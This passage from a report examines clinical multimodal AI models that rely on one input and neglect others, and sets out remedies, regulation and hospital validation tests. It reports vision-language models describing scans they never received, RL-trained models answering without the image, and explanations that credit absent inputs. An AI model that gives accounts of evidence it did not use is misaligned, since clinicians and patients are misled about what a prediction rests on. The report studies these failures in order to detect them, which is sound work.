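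The framework classifies an estimate as correct if it is on the right side of the cut-off and close to the true value, imprecise if it is on the right side but further from the true value, and a critical error if it is on the wrong side. It also divides critical errors that appear only after the input is removed into loud and silent ones. Loud errors are near the cut-off, so a monitor could flag the case for a second look, while silent errors are far from it.

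The table shows how these categories apply to an invented patient whose true ejection fraction is 30%. In this example, "close" to the true value or the cut-off means within 5 points.

| Model's estimate | Category |
|---|---|
| 33% | Correct |
| 38% | Imprecise |
| 43% | Critical, loud |
| 55% | Critical, silent |

This kind of monitor would also flag many correct estimates near 40%. The researchers acknowledge that distance from the cut-off is only a rough substitute for a well-calibrated measure of the model's confidence.

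The method was tested on echocardiograms and ECGs from MIMIC-IV, but patients who had both tests close together were hard to find. Of 6,324 echocardiogram studies from patients who also had an ECG at some point, only 1,678 had an ECG within 24 hours. Requiring a hospital admission left 1,208 studies from 1,003 patients.

The model combined the outputs of two fixed encoders through attention. The researchers trained it on complete pairs, then replaced one input with zeros for 245 test cases without retraining.

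| Inputs available | Average error (percentage points) | AUROC for 40% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Echocardiogram and ECG | 10.28 | 0.766 |
| Echocardiogram only | 15.13 | 0.750 |
| ECG only | 18.57 | 0.693 |

Without the echocardiogram, the model's average error in estimating ejection fraction nearly doubled. Its reliance on this input was justified, because the recorded ejection fractions had been measured by echocardiogram. But a clinic with only an ECG machine would get much worse estimates from the same model.

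Losing the ECG raised the error by almost half but barely changed the AUROC. This may be because the zeros moved most estimates in the same direction. That would barely affect how the model ranked patients, but it could push many estimates across the 40% cut-off. As with other blank inputs, the zeros themselves may also have caused some of the added error. The results come from a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

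The researchers have not yet sorted the errors for these real patients into the framework's categories. Their figures for silent failures come from artificial data. They designed the data so that the echocardiogram was a strong guide to ejection fraction in all but about 18% of cases, where only the ECG was informative.

Across 12 runs on the artificial data, removing the echocardiogram raised the average error by 5.5 points, and removing the ECG raised it by 1.8. The silent rates were almost the same, at 31% and 32%. An input's effect on accuracy therefore does not necessarily show how easy it is to catch the errors caused by losing it. This has not yet been tested on data from real patients.

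A second artificial test added simulated laboratory values as a third modality and used 225 test cases. The table's figure for all three inputs is derived from the reported 3.8-point increase when the echocardiogram is removed.

| Inputs available (simulated) | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All three | 7.5 |
| Echocardiogram and either other input | About 8.3 |
| Echocardiogram only | 9.7 |
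| ECG and laboratory values | 11.3 |
| ECG only | 12.9 |
| Laboratory values only | 13.4 |

Adding the laboratory values reduced the error by only 0.7 points when both the ECG and the echocardiogram were present, but by 1.6 points when only the ECG was. An input that seems almost useless in an ordinary ablation can therefore help more than twice as much when the dominant input is missing, provided that the model has learned to use it.

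The effect of a missing input also depends on the diagnosis. In *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026) disabled inputs in a trained model that combined MIMIC-IV records, notes and chest X-rays. The model's predictions of cerebrovascular disease, which affects the brain's blood vessels, became much worse without notes but hardly changed without X-rays. A hospital with incomplete notes would therefore need to check the model's performance on that diagnosis separately, since an average over all 25 conditions could hide the problem.

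Software can easily detect that an entire echocardiogram is missing and warn the user, regardless of the model's estimate. It is harder to detect that an input's meaning has changed since training.

### When the dominant input changes its meaning

A new scanner can change a model's input even when the patient has not changed. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that predict cancer outcomes from brightness, texture and shape measured in medical images. These measurements vary with X-ray tube voltage, CT slice thickness, MRI magnet strength and image reconstruction software. Brightness and texture are especially sensitive, while shape is generally more stable.

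Zheng notes that clinicians' documentation habits also change over time and that some diagnoses are recorded only when billing requires them. If a model relied on a billing code as a sign of disease, a new payment rule could change its predictions for patients whose health had not changed.

Another input can help only if the model has learned to use it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with grey and coloured digits, the network trained on both did badly once colour no longer reliably indicated the digit, although the grey images were still enough to identify it. A model that relied on one hospital's note template could fail in the same way at a hospital with a different template, even if the X-rays there were just as informative.

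Learning to use both inputs does not fully solve the problem either. In the earlier example, the laboratory test is right for 90% of patients at the first hospital but 70% at the new one, while the scan is right for 80% at both. A model that weighs the two inputs as it learned to at the first hospital still follows the laboratory test whenever they conflict, so it is right for 70% of patients at the new hospital, the same as a model that ignores the scan.

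Both models are wrong for 30% of patients, but they differ in how often they are wrong with high confidence. The model that ignores the scan reports 90% confidence for everyone. The model that weighs both test results is highly confident only when they agree, so it is wrong with high confidence only for the 6% of patients (0.3 × 0.2) for whom both tests are wrong. For the other 24% it gets wrong, it reports only 69% confidence, which could prompt a doctor to check.

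Yang and colleagues report that the developer of the early Epic Sepsis Model gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while an independent evaluation of 38,455 hospitalizations found 0.63. The two evaluations may have differed in other ways, and the tool did not use images, so the comparison cannot show whether a second modality would have helped.

Much of the evidence on multimodal models comes from a single hospital or health system, including the MIMIC and UC San Diego results for records and X-rays and the echocardiogram test. Liang, Pan and Xiong also used eICU, a collection from 208 US hospitals, but there the "modalities" were ten groups of entries in the structured record, so the experiment did not test whether a model trained on MIMIC's notes and images works elsewhere. In cancer imaging, Missaoui and colleagues cite a review of ovarian cancer models that found that small cohorts and a lack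 of prospective external validation were common limitations.

### How reliance could harm patients

The most direct risk is that a model fails without any visible sign. Tests with missing images showed that vision-language models can write a convincing report on a scan they never received. A fusion model that replaces a missing input with zeros still returns an ordinary-looking risk estimate. There is good evidence of such failures in vision-language models, but for fusion models the only figures on silent errors come from the artificial heart data.

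Doctors may also lose an independent check on their own judgment. Suppose a model uses only the scan to make a yes-or-no diagnosis, is right 80% of the time, and makes errors unrelated to those in the doctor's notes. It would give the correct diagnosis for 80% of the patients whose notes were wrong. A model that received both the scan and the notes but followed the notes would repeat every wrong diagnosis, and a doctor who believed it had used the scan could take its agreement as confirmation.

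It is an inference that a doctor would be misled in this way, but some evidence supports the part about the model's behaviour. In Raju and colleagues' experiment with masked reports, the fusion model followed the text even in the one persistent disagreement where the text was wrong.

Explanations can make the problem worse by citing evidence that the model did not use. Explanations of Kamalov's dementia models, for example, credited tests that were absent from the input. An explanation could also cite an input that has become, in Zheng's words, "functionally decorative". A doctor who sees a PET scan listed as a reason for a prediction might decide that the patient doesn't need one. Researchers have measured the misleading explanations, but the effect on doctors' decisions described here is again an inference.

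Patients with incomplete records may get worse predictions. In the readmission study, the model's AUROC was 0.822 for the 254 test patients with all four inputs but 0.773 for all 4,000. A developer who tested it only on complete records would therefore overstate how well it works for most patients. Similarly, Yin and colleagues found that the typical gain from fusion almost disappeared in a cohort where three-quarters of stays had no X-ray.

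But these groups differ in more than their missing inputs. The model did almost as well for patients with only structured records and a radiology report (0.820), and it did worse for those with records and a discharge summary than for those with records alone. A fairer test would hide some inputs from the model for patients with complete records, because it would compare predictions for the same people. The echocardiogram experiment did this and found a large increase in error. If poorer clinics are less likely to have the equipment, that error would affect their patients more.

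These experiments measure wrong predictions. Whether a wrong prediction harms a patient also depends on what the doctor does with it, and none of these results shows that a model's reliance on one input injured a patient.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some health care AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) contains non-binding recommendations for companies that want to market such devices.

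According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft's requests to companies include validating performance on data from sites that did not supply the training data, planning patient subgroup analyses in advance, and not cleaning the test data.

Each request could help expose reliance on a single source. Data from a new site can reveal that a model depends on one hospital's note template, though a lower overall score would not show which input is responsible. Test data that keeps its missing values can show what happens when a scan is missing. A company could also report results separately for patients without a scan, alongside the usual comparisons by age or sex.

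The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA (2026) is also seeking comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before they reach the market and how to monitor them afterwards, which is particularly relevant to vision-language models.

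Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, legally requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A failed X-ray upload seems to be such a fault, although the article does not prescribe a test for missing modalities.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new start date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, a group that included medical devices in the original Act. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are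 in place first.

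## Training and design changes meant to restore the ignored input

Developers have tried to correct single-source reliance by changing how a model trains, how it combines its inputs, or what it checks before answering. Most studies of these remedies report higher test scores, but scores can rise even if the model uses the neglected input no more than before. Fewer studies remove or swap that input in the trained model, which gives better evidence of whether the model uses it.

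### Hiding inputs during training

A multimodal model can remove most of its training error using one input before it has learned much from the others. Modality dropout is meant to prevent this by hiding some inputs at random during training. When the notes are hidden, the model can reduce its error only by learning from the scan.

*GLR-MM* (Sharma, Maheshwari and Manali, 2026) tested different amounts of dropout on 9,620 intensive care stays from MIMIC. Its model predicts death in hospital from diagnoses, notes, laboratory text, a chest X-ray and a table of measurements. The model estimates a missing input's vector from the patient's other inputs and from similar patients.

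| Inputs hidden in training | AUROC, all inputs | AUROC, half hidden | AUPRC, all inputs | AUPRC, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.861 | 0.854 | 0.536 | 0.480 |
| 30% | 0.869 | 0.862 | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| 50% | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.566 | 0.530 |

Heavier dropout improved every score, including those for patients with complete inputs. But the tiny drop in AUROC when half the inputs are hidden overstates how well the model performs with missing inputs. For each test patient, the researchers hid inputs in ten random ways and averaged the ten predictions before calculating the scores. At a rate of 50%, the chance that a given input was hidden all ten times is about 1 in 1,000, so almost every averaged prediction drew on every input. Averaging can't supply the missing information in this way when a real patient has no X-ray.

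The study also had no version trained without dropout, and it did not measure which inputs the model relied on. It therefore shows that heavier dropout can raise scores, but not that dropout restores a neglected input.

### Rebalancing the speed of learning

Rebalancing methods address differences in how quickly a model's branches learn. OGM-GE compares the branches' confidence during training and shrinks the updates to the most confident one. Gradient Blending weights each branch's loss by how much that branch is overfitting.

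Some evidence for this approach is encouraging. In Wu and colleagues' gesture experiments, adjusting the learning speeds made the network use its two cameras more evenly. In Yin and colleagues' comparison on MIMIC, the two methods with the best average ranks both adjust training to help the weaker input.

Kaffeza and colleagues got much less favourable results when they tested several such methods on sentiment analysis. They used two collections of video clips, MOSI and MOSEI, tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and averaged five runs. The table shows each method's change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with joining the vectors and training as usual.

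| Method | Audio and video, MOSI | Audio and video, MOSEI | Text and video, MOSI | Text and video, MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGM-GE | −2.45 | −0.15 | −0.85 | −0.41 |
| AGM | −1.20 | +0.16 | +0.26 | +0.16 |
| PMR | −3.41 | −0.11 | +1.16 | +0.30 |
| ReconBoost | −7.64 | +0.59 | +0.44 | +0.79 |
| Training each encoder alone first | −3.47 | 0.00 | +1.37 | +1.23 |

With text and video, where text dominates, training each encoder alone before joint training worked better than all four rebalancing methods. Kaffeza and colleagues argue that the methods measure the wrong thing, because a branch's training loss can fall quickly whether the branch has found a good signal or is memorizing noise.

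They also tried estimating each input's importance from 100 or 200 clips kept out of training. This made text and video contribute more evenly for one method, AGM, but did not consistently improve accuracy. They conclude that modality imbalance remains unsolved and that future methods should judge an input by its performance on held-out data.

Accuracy alone doesn't fully support that conclusion. If the video adds little information to the words, a method could make the network use the video without raising its accuracy. The networks were also simple, and the task was not medical. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a rebalanced clinical model has learned to use its scans.

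### A separate loss for each input

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *UniMod*, require a vision-language model to make a diagnosis from the image alone, from the text alone and from both. They add up the three losses:

classification loss = loss(both) + loss(image only) + loss(text only)

A loss for the image alone stays high until the model can diagnose from the image, however well it does with the text. In the earlier example with two equally informative inputs, adding this loss would raise the model's image-based confidence from 62% to at least 93% after the same amount of training.

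The single-input losses are meaningful only if the text tokens carry no information from the image. UniMod therefore blocks attention between image and text tokens, and only the token that produces the final answer can attend to both. UniMod also adds one loss term that pulls a patient's image and text vectors together and another that pulls together the vectors of patients with the same diagnosis.

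The researchers tested UniMod on two datasets, each with 7,000 training cases and 2,000 test cases. Harvard-Glaucoma pairs photographs of the retina with clinical notes. CheXpert Plus pairs chest X-rays with radiology reports, and the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. The researchers deleted explicit mentions of the diagnosis from the text, but text alone still gave an AUROC of 0.961 on CheXpert Plus, so the reports must have kept strong indirect clues.

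| AUROC | Harvard-Glaucoma | CheXpert Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.734 | 0.909 |
| Text only | 0.814 | 0.961 |
| Both, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.716 | 0.908 |
| Both, OGM-GE | 0.835 | 0.918 |
| Both, Gradient Blending | 0.837 | 0.919 |
| Both, UniMod | 0.850 | 0.966 |

On both datasets, ordinary fine-tuning with two inputs gave a worse model than using text alone. The combined loss fell to 0.026, while the image loss stayed at 0.774, though the paper's text does not link these values to either dataset. The image predictions were worse than giving every patient a 50% chance of disease, which would produce a loss of 0.693. With UniMod on Harvard-Glaucoma, the final losses were 0.415 for both inputs combined, 0.612 for the image and 0.412 for the text.

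Besides neglecting the image, the model seems to have memorized training cases during ordinary fine-tuning. Its combined training loss of 0.026 is extremely low for a model with a test AUROC of 0.716 or even 0.908.

On CheXpert Plus, the ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.91 from text and 0.33 from the image. UniMod reduced this gap from 0.58 to 0.06. But an AUROC of 0.33 means the model tended to rank patients in the wrong order, and reversing its ranking would give 0.67. The image branch had therefore learned some information, although ordinary training had never required it to make predictions by itself. With the ranking reversed, the original gap would be 0.24, so the reported reduction probably exaggerates the improvement.

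The researchers also removed each input from the finished models. The scores with both inputs match those for Harvard-Glaucoma.

| Inputs at test time | Ordinary fine-tuning | UniMod |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.716 | 0.850 |
| Text only | 0.703 | 0.813 |
| Image only | 0.627 | 0.736 |

Removing the photograph lowered the ordinary model's score by 0.013 and UniMod's by 0.037. The larger drop is the best evidence that UniMod used the image more, and a swap test would strengthen the case.

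When one input was missing, UniMod did about as well as a model trained only on the remaining input. A hospital could get the same protection against missing inputs by keeping two single-input models. The study did not test whether averaging those models' predictions would match UniMod when both inputs are present. On CheXpert Plus, UniMod's lead over text alone was only 0.005.

Gu and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the separate losses. However, when they replaced those losses with gradient rebalancing and kept the terms that align the vectors, the AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.857 for the full method in the same test. The alignment terms may therefore explain much of UniMod's lead over the other methods. Pulling a patient's image and text vectors together is also risky because it penalizes information that appears in only one of them, and that information is often the main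 reason to have a second input. The term that pulls them together did no visible harm here, since removing it lowered the AUROC on both datasets.

### When balance makes a model worse

Forcing a model to weigh its inputs equally can make it less accurate, even when both inputs are useful. In the earlier example, the laboratory test is right for 90% of patients and the scan for 80%. A model that gave them equal weight and guessed whenever they disagreed would be right for 85% of patients, fewer than with the laboratory test alone. If the scan were no better than a coin toss, the model's accuracy would fall to 70%.

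Separate losses are safer in this respect because they push each branch to learn what it can, while still letting the model give a poor input little weight in the final prediction. But if the scans contain no information about the diagnosis, the scan branch can reduce its training loss only by memorizing patients, which is a particular danger in small cohorts.

The sentiment results are consistent with this concern, since every rebalancing method lowered accuracy on MOSI's audio and video, which are both weak inputs. The study does not establish the cause, but a developer could check for this harm by training a second version of the model with scans shuffled between patients. If the remedy makes that version worse than a model without scans, it is forcing the model to use noise. The comparison needs held-out patients, because memorizing scans would improve the training score.

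### Rewarding correct answers about images

The reinforcement learning that developers often use to improve vision-language models gives the same reward whether the model found the answer in the image or guessed it from the question.

*Beyond Accuracy* compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained this way on medical questions without images, and one trained on questions with images. Each version answered 400 questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks, with the right image, a plain grey image, and an image from another question. The table gives average percentages.

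| Version | Correct, right image | Correct, grey image | Correct, wrong image | Answers changed by wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| Trained on text | 56.3 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 39.8 |

The version trained with images was the most accurate but changed its answer least often when given the wrong image. The problem was clearest on PMC-VQA, the collection that supplied its training questions. Training raised its accuracy there from 50% to 57% with the right image, but from 25% to 44% with the wrong one. It had apparently learned a lot about answering such questions without the image.

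The evidence that training reduced the use of images overall is weaker. When given the wrong image, the original model lost 12.7 points of accuracy and the version trained with images lost 10.0, but each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. On VQA-RAD, the version trained with images changed only 29% of its answers, yet it lost 17 points of accuracy, more than either of the others. It may have been using the image more selectively, since a high rate of changed answers can also come from a model changing them at random.

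Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* uses as its main illustration a case in which the version trained with images did better. The researchers asked whether the liver was normal but replaced the abdominal CT with a chest X-ray. The version trained with images flagged the mismatch and declined to judge the liver. The version trained on text also noted that an X-ray was unsuitable, but still called the liver normal. This is only one case, and the averages do not show that training with images generally makes a model more responsive to a wrong scan.

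A better reward would require the model to distinguish between images that are paired with the same question but have different answers. Zafar et al. (2026) similarly trained CORAL, a 7-billion-parameter model, using similar-looking wrong images as contrasts. Penalizing a model for what it writes about images is riskier. In the earlier preference-training experiment, the model stopped mentioning scans, but its best diagnostic scores also fell.

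### Routes with visible weights

Another approach is to build a fusion model whose structure shows where each prediction came from. Hooman and colleagues give their model ten routes for combining records, notes and X-rays. Three routes use one input each. Six use one input to interpret another, with a separate route for each direction, and the last combines all three. The model calculates how strongly each route is active for a patient and how relevant it is to a diagnosis:

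route weight = activation × relevance

If an input is missing, the software switches off every route that uses it and rescales the remaining routes, without retraining. The table shows the AUROC for different combinations of available inputs.

| Inputs available | Death in hospital | 25 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Notes | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| X-ray | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Records and notes | 0.74 | 0.71 |
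| Records and X-ray | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The model did worse at predicting death with records and an X-ray than with records alone, so a hospital without notes would get better predictions by withholding the X-ray too. The model had trained only on patients with records, X-rays and notes, so it had never learned to combine only two of them. Switching off routes is a convenient way to handle missing data, but dropout during training would probably still be necessary.

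The weights only partly show which inputs the model uses, because the route that combines all three inputs usually had the highest weight, and its vector could still depend mostly on the notes. Removing inputs was more informative. For acute cerebrovascular disease, the F1 score was 0.61 with all three inputs, 0.60 without the X-ray and 0.12 without the notes. The model would also score about 0.12 by giving every patient the diagnosis.

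Hooman and colleagues suspect a shortcut, and they may be right. But a chest X-ray reveals little about a stroke, while the notes may describe symptoms or a brain scan. Someone would have to read the notes to find out whether the model was using good evidence or a diagnosis a doctor had already written down.

### Declining to answer

Abstention can prevent a model from answering as if it had an input that is missing, but it doesn't make the model use an input it neglects. In the simplest version, the hospital's software checks that a scan has arrived before sending the request.

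Rejecting every incomplete case would be impractical for many models. In Wang and Yang's MIMIC data, a model that required records, notes and an X-ray would exclude almost two-thirds of patients. A more useful rule would depend on the expected error with the available inputs. In the earlier example, where the cut-off for referral was 20%, a model that ignored the scan would have to refer every patient without a laboratory result. A model that could read the scan would have a 20% chance of error for these patients, right at the cut-off.

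### Comparing answers with and without the image

A system can also test its own dependence on an image each time it answers. The Mirage researchers cite a companion study of heart tests, *MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026). The MARCUS system has separate expert models for electrocardiograms, echocardiograms and cardiac MRI, all based on a small version of Qwen2.5-VL. A coordinating program splits a doctor's question, sends the parts to the relevant experts and combines their answers.

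The project's software documentation, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), describes how the program checks an expert's answer:

1. It rephrases the question three times and compares the answers.
2. It asks the question again without the image. If the expert gives a similar answer with similar confidence, the program flags a possible mirage.
3. It calculates a confidence score from the agreement between the rephrased questions and the difference that the image made. If the score is low, the system declines to answer or adds a warning.

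AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for MARCUS, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. Asadi and colleagues report that the expert models on their own produced mirages at rates comparable to those of general-purpose models, and that the check removed them without reducing diagnostic accuracy. This suggests that MARCUS's lower rate is due to the check rather than to medical training.

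The documentation gives no figures for computing or delay. Each expert has to answer at least four times instead of once, so a question that involves all three experts needs at least 12 answers instead of three. The experts are small and could run in parallel, which would limit the delay but not the computing.

A mirage rate of zero does not measure how often the system wrongly declines to answer when it has a good scan. When an image confirms what the question already suggested, the answer should stay the same. In the example with the laboratory test and the scan, the scan never changes the most likely diagnosis, so a check that compared only the diagnoses would flag every patient. To avoid this, the check would have to detect the change in confidence. It could also pass a model that responds to the image but misreads it, as Mistral-Small-4-119B seemed to do in the swap tests.

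The accuracy figures for MARCUS should also be compared with a suitable baseline. In the released benchmark, "None of the other options" is the correct answer to about half of the echocardiogram questions and two-thirds of the MRI questions. A model that always chose it would score about 50% and 67%, respectively. MARCUS scored 67% and 88% on the Stanford questions, but it is unclear from the documentation whether those scores come from this version of the benchmark.

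A check that uses fewer resources might examine the model's internal activations while it answers. Ben-Levi and colleagues built a classifier that does this, but it was much less accurate on specialist questions than on simple radiology ones, and a hospital can't use it on a closed model.

### Tests to run before a hospital uses a model

Whichever of these remedies is used, a hospital still needs to test the finished model on its own patients' records. It could run the following sequence of tests on stored copies, so that no altered scan or note reaches a clinician. It should decide beforehand which results would rule the model out. For the swap tests, 100 correctly answered cases per diagnosis would give a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points.

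1. Record when each input becomes available, and remove anything written after the time of the prediction. Check that no test patient was in the training data. Patients who appeared in both sets inflated the scores in Bui and colleagues' audit.

2. Count which inputs recent patients actually had, and score the model separately for each common combination. The readmission model did worse overall than it did for patients with complete inputs. Sharma and colleagues likewise advise choosing a model according to the gaps a hospital expects, because a rival method beat theirs when few inputs were missing and lost when half were.

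3. Compare the model with well-trained models that use one input each, and with a constant answer. These comparisons would expose failures like those of the ordinary model in the UniMod study and of LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answered Yes.

4. Replace each scan with one from another patient, once with the same diagnosis and once with the opposite one. Report the results for each diagnosis, since they differed greatly between pneumonia and partly collapsed lungs in the earlier swap tests.

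5. Keep the scan and change the text, using a known mixture of correct and misleading notes. Check whether the model's confidence falls when the two conflict. GPT-5.5 rarely identified the true finding when a preliminary note was misleading.

6. Send requests with a missing scan, a blank one and one of the wrong body part, through the same software that clinicians will use. A line stating that a file was attached made models more likely to describe images they had never received.

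7. Run the model on new patients without showing anyone its predictions, and keep the cut-off fixed. The ventilation model at UC San Diego ranked patients well but detected far fewer cases than its cut-off was meant to.

8. Repeat the swap tests after a change of scanner, note template or model version, and track how often the inputs disagree. The hospital could notice a rise in conflicts before it knew any patient's true diagnosis.
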